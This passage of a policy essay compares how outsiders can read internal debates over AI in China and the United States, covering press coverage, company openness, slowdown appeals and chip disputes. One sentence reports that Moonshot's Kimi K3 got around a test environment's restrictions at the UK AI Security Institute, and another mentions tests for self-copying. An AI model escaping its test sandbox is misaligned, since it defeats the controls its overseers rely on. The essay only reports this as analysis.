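Suppose, hypothetically, that the model scores 0.8 on the old period and 0.78 on the new one. The index is 0.02, and little has changed. If the model scores only 0.55 on the new period, the index rises to 0.25, and a researcher would look at which articles it misjudged. Chan and Zhong applied this method to newspapers going back to 1951 and matched large values of the index with events such as the Great Leap Forward and the economic reforms that began in 1978.

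The researchers knew which events to look for, so the matches make the method look better than it is. The index also measures change, not disagreement. It might jump because one faction had beaten another or because all the leaders had changed their minds together, and it would stay flat during a fight that editors kept out of the newspaper. A run of dramatic foreign news about AI could also move articles onto the front page without any change in Chinese policy.

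### What outsiders can see inside Chinese AI companies

The heads of Chinese AI companies often speak frankly about strategy. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that Chinese researchers still preferred safe problems and that too few would take very risky bets. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates the discussion, in which he and senior figures from Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) talked about chips, business models and whether China could overtake the United States.

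Open arguments about safety are much rarer. Kevin Xu, who runs a technology fund, told AFP that Chinese and American concerns about AI safety were largely similar, but that in China they "don't get litigated or go viral in public", according to Gulf News. Some disputes over other matters have become public. In July 2025 an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted a long complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub, alleging that colleagues had built some of them from competitors' models. Huawei had already denied copying. Outsiders could read the accusation but could not confirm who had written it or how many colleagues agreed.

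Outsiders learn even less from departures. Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, announced his resignation in a few words on X in March 2026. Press reports linked it to a reorganisation of his team, but he gave no reason. No Chinese researcher is known to have publicly accused an employer of neglecting safety when resigning, as Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon did.

Chinese developers also publish less about their safety tests. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for dangers such as copying themselves and helping with cyberattacks. The report relied on one unnamed source, and DeepSeek had not released the results. Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the testers found anything worrying or whether managers listened to them.

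Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can learn more about the models than about the people who build them. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not answer Reuters' questions about it. Outsiders would not know if Moonshot's engineers had seen similar behaviour and argued about whether to release the model.

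Staff at Chinese laboratories may really argue less about AI catastrophe. Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a story carried by Mint, that they were months or more behind the Americans and that an existential threat seemed distant. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said that researchers at American laboratories may see more dangerous things, and that Chinese laboratories have less of a culture of studying AI's effects on society. Chinese staff may soon have more to disagree about. In July Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself and would also invest billions of dollars in understanding how AI makes decisions.

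### Washington argues in public

In September 2026 outsiders could follow the American dispute over AI through public statements. Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown, but Huang Weiman told readers in Singapore, in *AI"养虎为患"论的"虎"是谁？*, that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need to slow innovation for the sake of safety. On 14 September Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. Asked about the slowdown that week, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

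Legislators were just as open. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari replied that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Senator Bernie Sanders also called for action.

Foreigners can sometimes even see how many people are on each side. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But the vote was a poor guide to the president's actions, because in December Trump signed an order directing his officials to challenge such laws. His posts in mid-September 2026 also gave little sign of what he would do over the next ten weeks. He signed the White House accord with AI executives, met Xi in Shenzhen, and said on 20 November that the two had agreed on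 "joint guardrails". He also said of superintelligence, "It may be too super."

Arguments among Trump's officials are harder to follow. Before Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Nvidia wanted permission to sell its advanced Blackwell chips to China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a few days after the meeting that senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had opposed the sale, and that Trump had therefore not raised it with Xi. Chinese officials who read this learned what the dispute was about and who had won, but too late to use it at the meeting. The advisers' victory was also only partial, because in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip.

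A rival watching Washington can easily find out that people disagree and what they want. Estimating each side's strength is harder because so much depends on the president, who may listen to different advisers in different months.

### Beijing and the "coordinated play"

In September, some Chinese state media treated appeals from Amodei, Altman and Musk as a trick. On 13 September the *Global Times* accused Anthropic of using a "Cold War playbook", and the next day *China Daily* called the three men's appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "fearmongering".

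They had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world and that the United States should keep restricting chip exports. He wanted American companies to coordinate with each other and with other democracies, not with China. Someone in Beijing who fully accepted his warning about the danger could still conclude that the remedy was meant to keep China behind.

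That isn't quite the same as thinking the fear was fake, and other Chinese coverage treated it as real. Cowhig's (2026) translation in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* shows that the *Global Times* itself had relayed the warnings of three Anthropic researchers on 10 September without calling them a plot. The Shanghai news site Guancha presented an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as an alarm from someone who knew the technology. A week after the "coordinated play" editorial, Yu Yongjie (2026) wrote in the *Beijing Youth Daily*, in *最该被恐惧的，是手握"致命武器"的人*, that Coxon and several executives wanted more caution and that Trump and Huang disagreed. Yu took the disagreement to be sincere, and wrote that in the US the government speaks for capital and nobody can restrain the companies.

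Chinese writers were therefore more willing to believe individual researchers than company heads acting together. This is sensible because Coxon gave up shares to speak, whereas a chief executive whose company is ahead may gain if everyone slows down at once. By mid-September the American companies had made no sacrifice as great as the Soviet withdrawal of technicians from China, which had made it hard to call the Sino-Soviet quarrel staged.

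Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the companies' calls for a slowdown are mainly a way to protect America's lead. If the companies would issue the same statement whether or not they were sincere, reading it leaves the estimate at 70 percent. If one of them then delays a valuable model on its own, and a sincerely worried company is five times as likely to do this as one that isn't, the estimate falls to about 32 percent.

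The editorials may not show what China's leaders believe. *China Daily* and the English edition of the *Global Times* are aimed largely at foreign readers, and the complaint that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global" sounds partly like a request to be included. Two days after dismissing the Americans, the same newspaper reported Chen's call for AI risk controls in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chinese officials also kept preparing for talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that both governments were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks, but that China feared "security" might be used to hold it back.

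Beijing could thus learn from visible dissent that some of the people building American AI were frightened of it. The dissent was much less useful for judging whether the United States would accept limits that also applied to itself.

### Scoring the two governments

The table applies the four tests to what outsiders knew before each decision, or by early December 2026 if there was no final decision. For the chip dispute, it counts press reports from before Trump met Xi.

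| Question | Existence | Subject | Strength | In time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: how strictly to regulate generative AI, 2023 | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly |
| China: how to balance speed and control, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No | No |
| US: whether to slow AI development, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| US: whether to sell Blackwell chips to China, October 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | No |

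The Soviet generals' objections over Afghanistan later came out, so historians can fault Western analysts for missing them. China's current files are closed, so nobody can tell whether analysts who see an agreed line on AI are missing a dispute or correctly reporting that there isn't one. By Zlotnick's rule, silence from a government this closed is almost no evidence either way.
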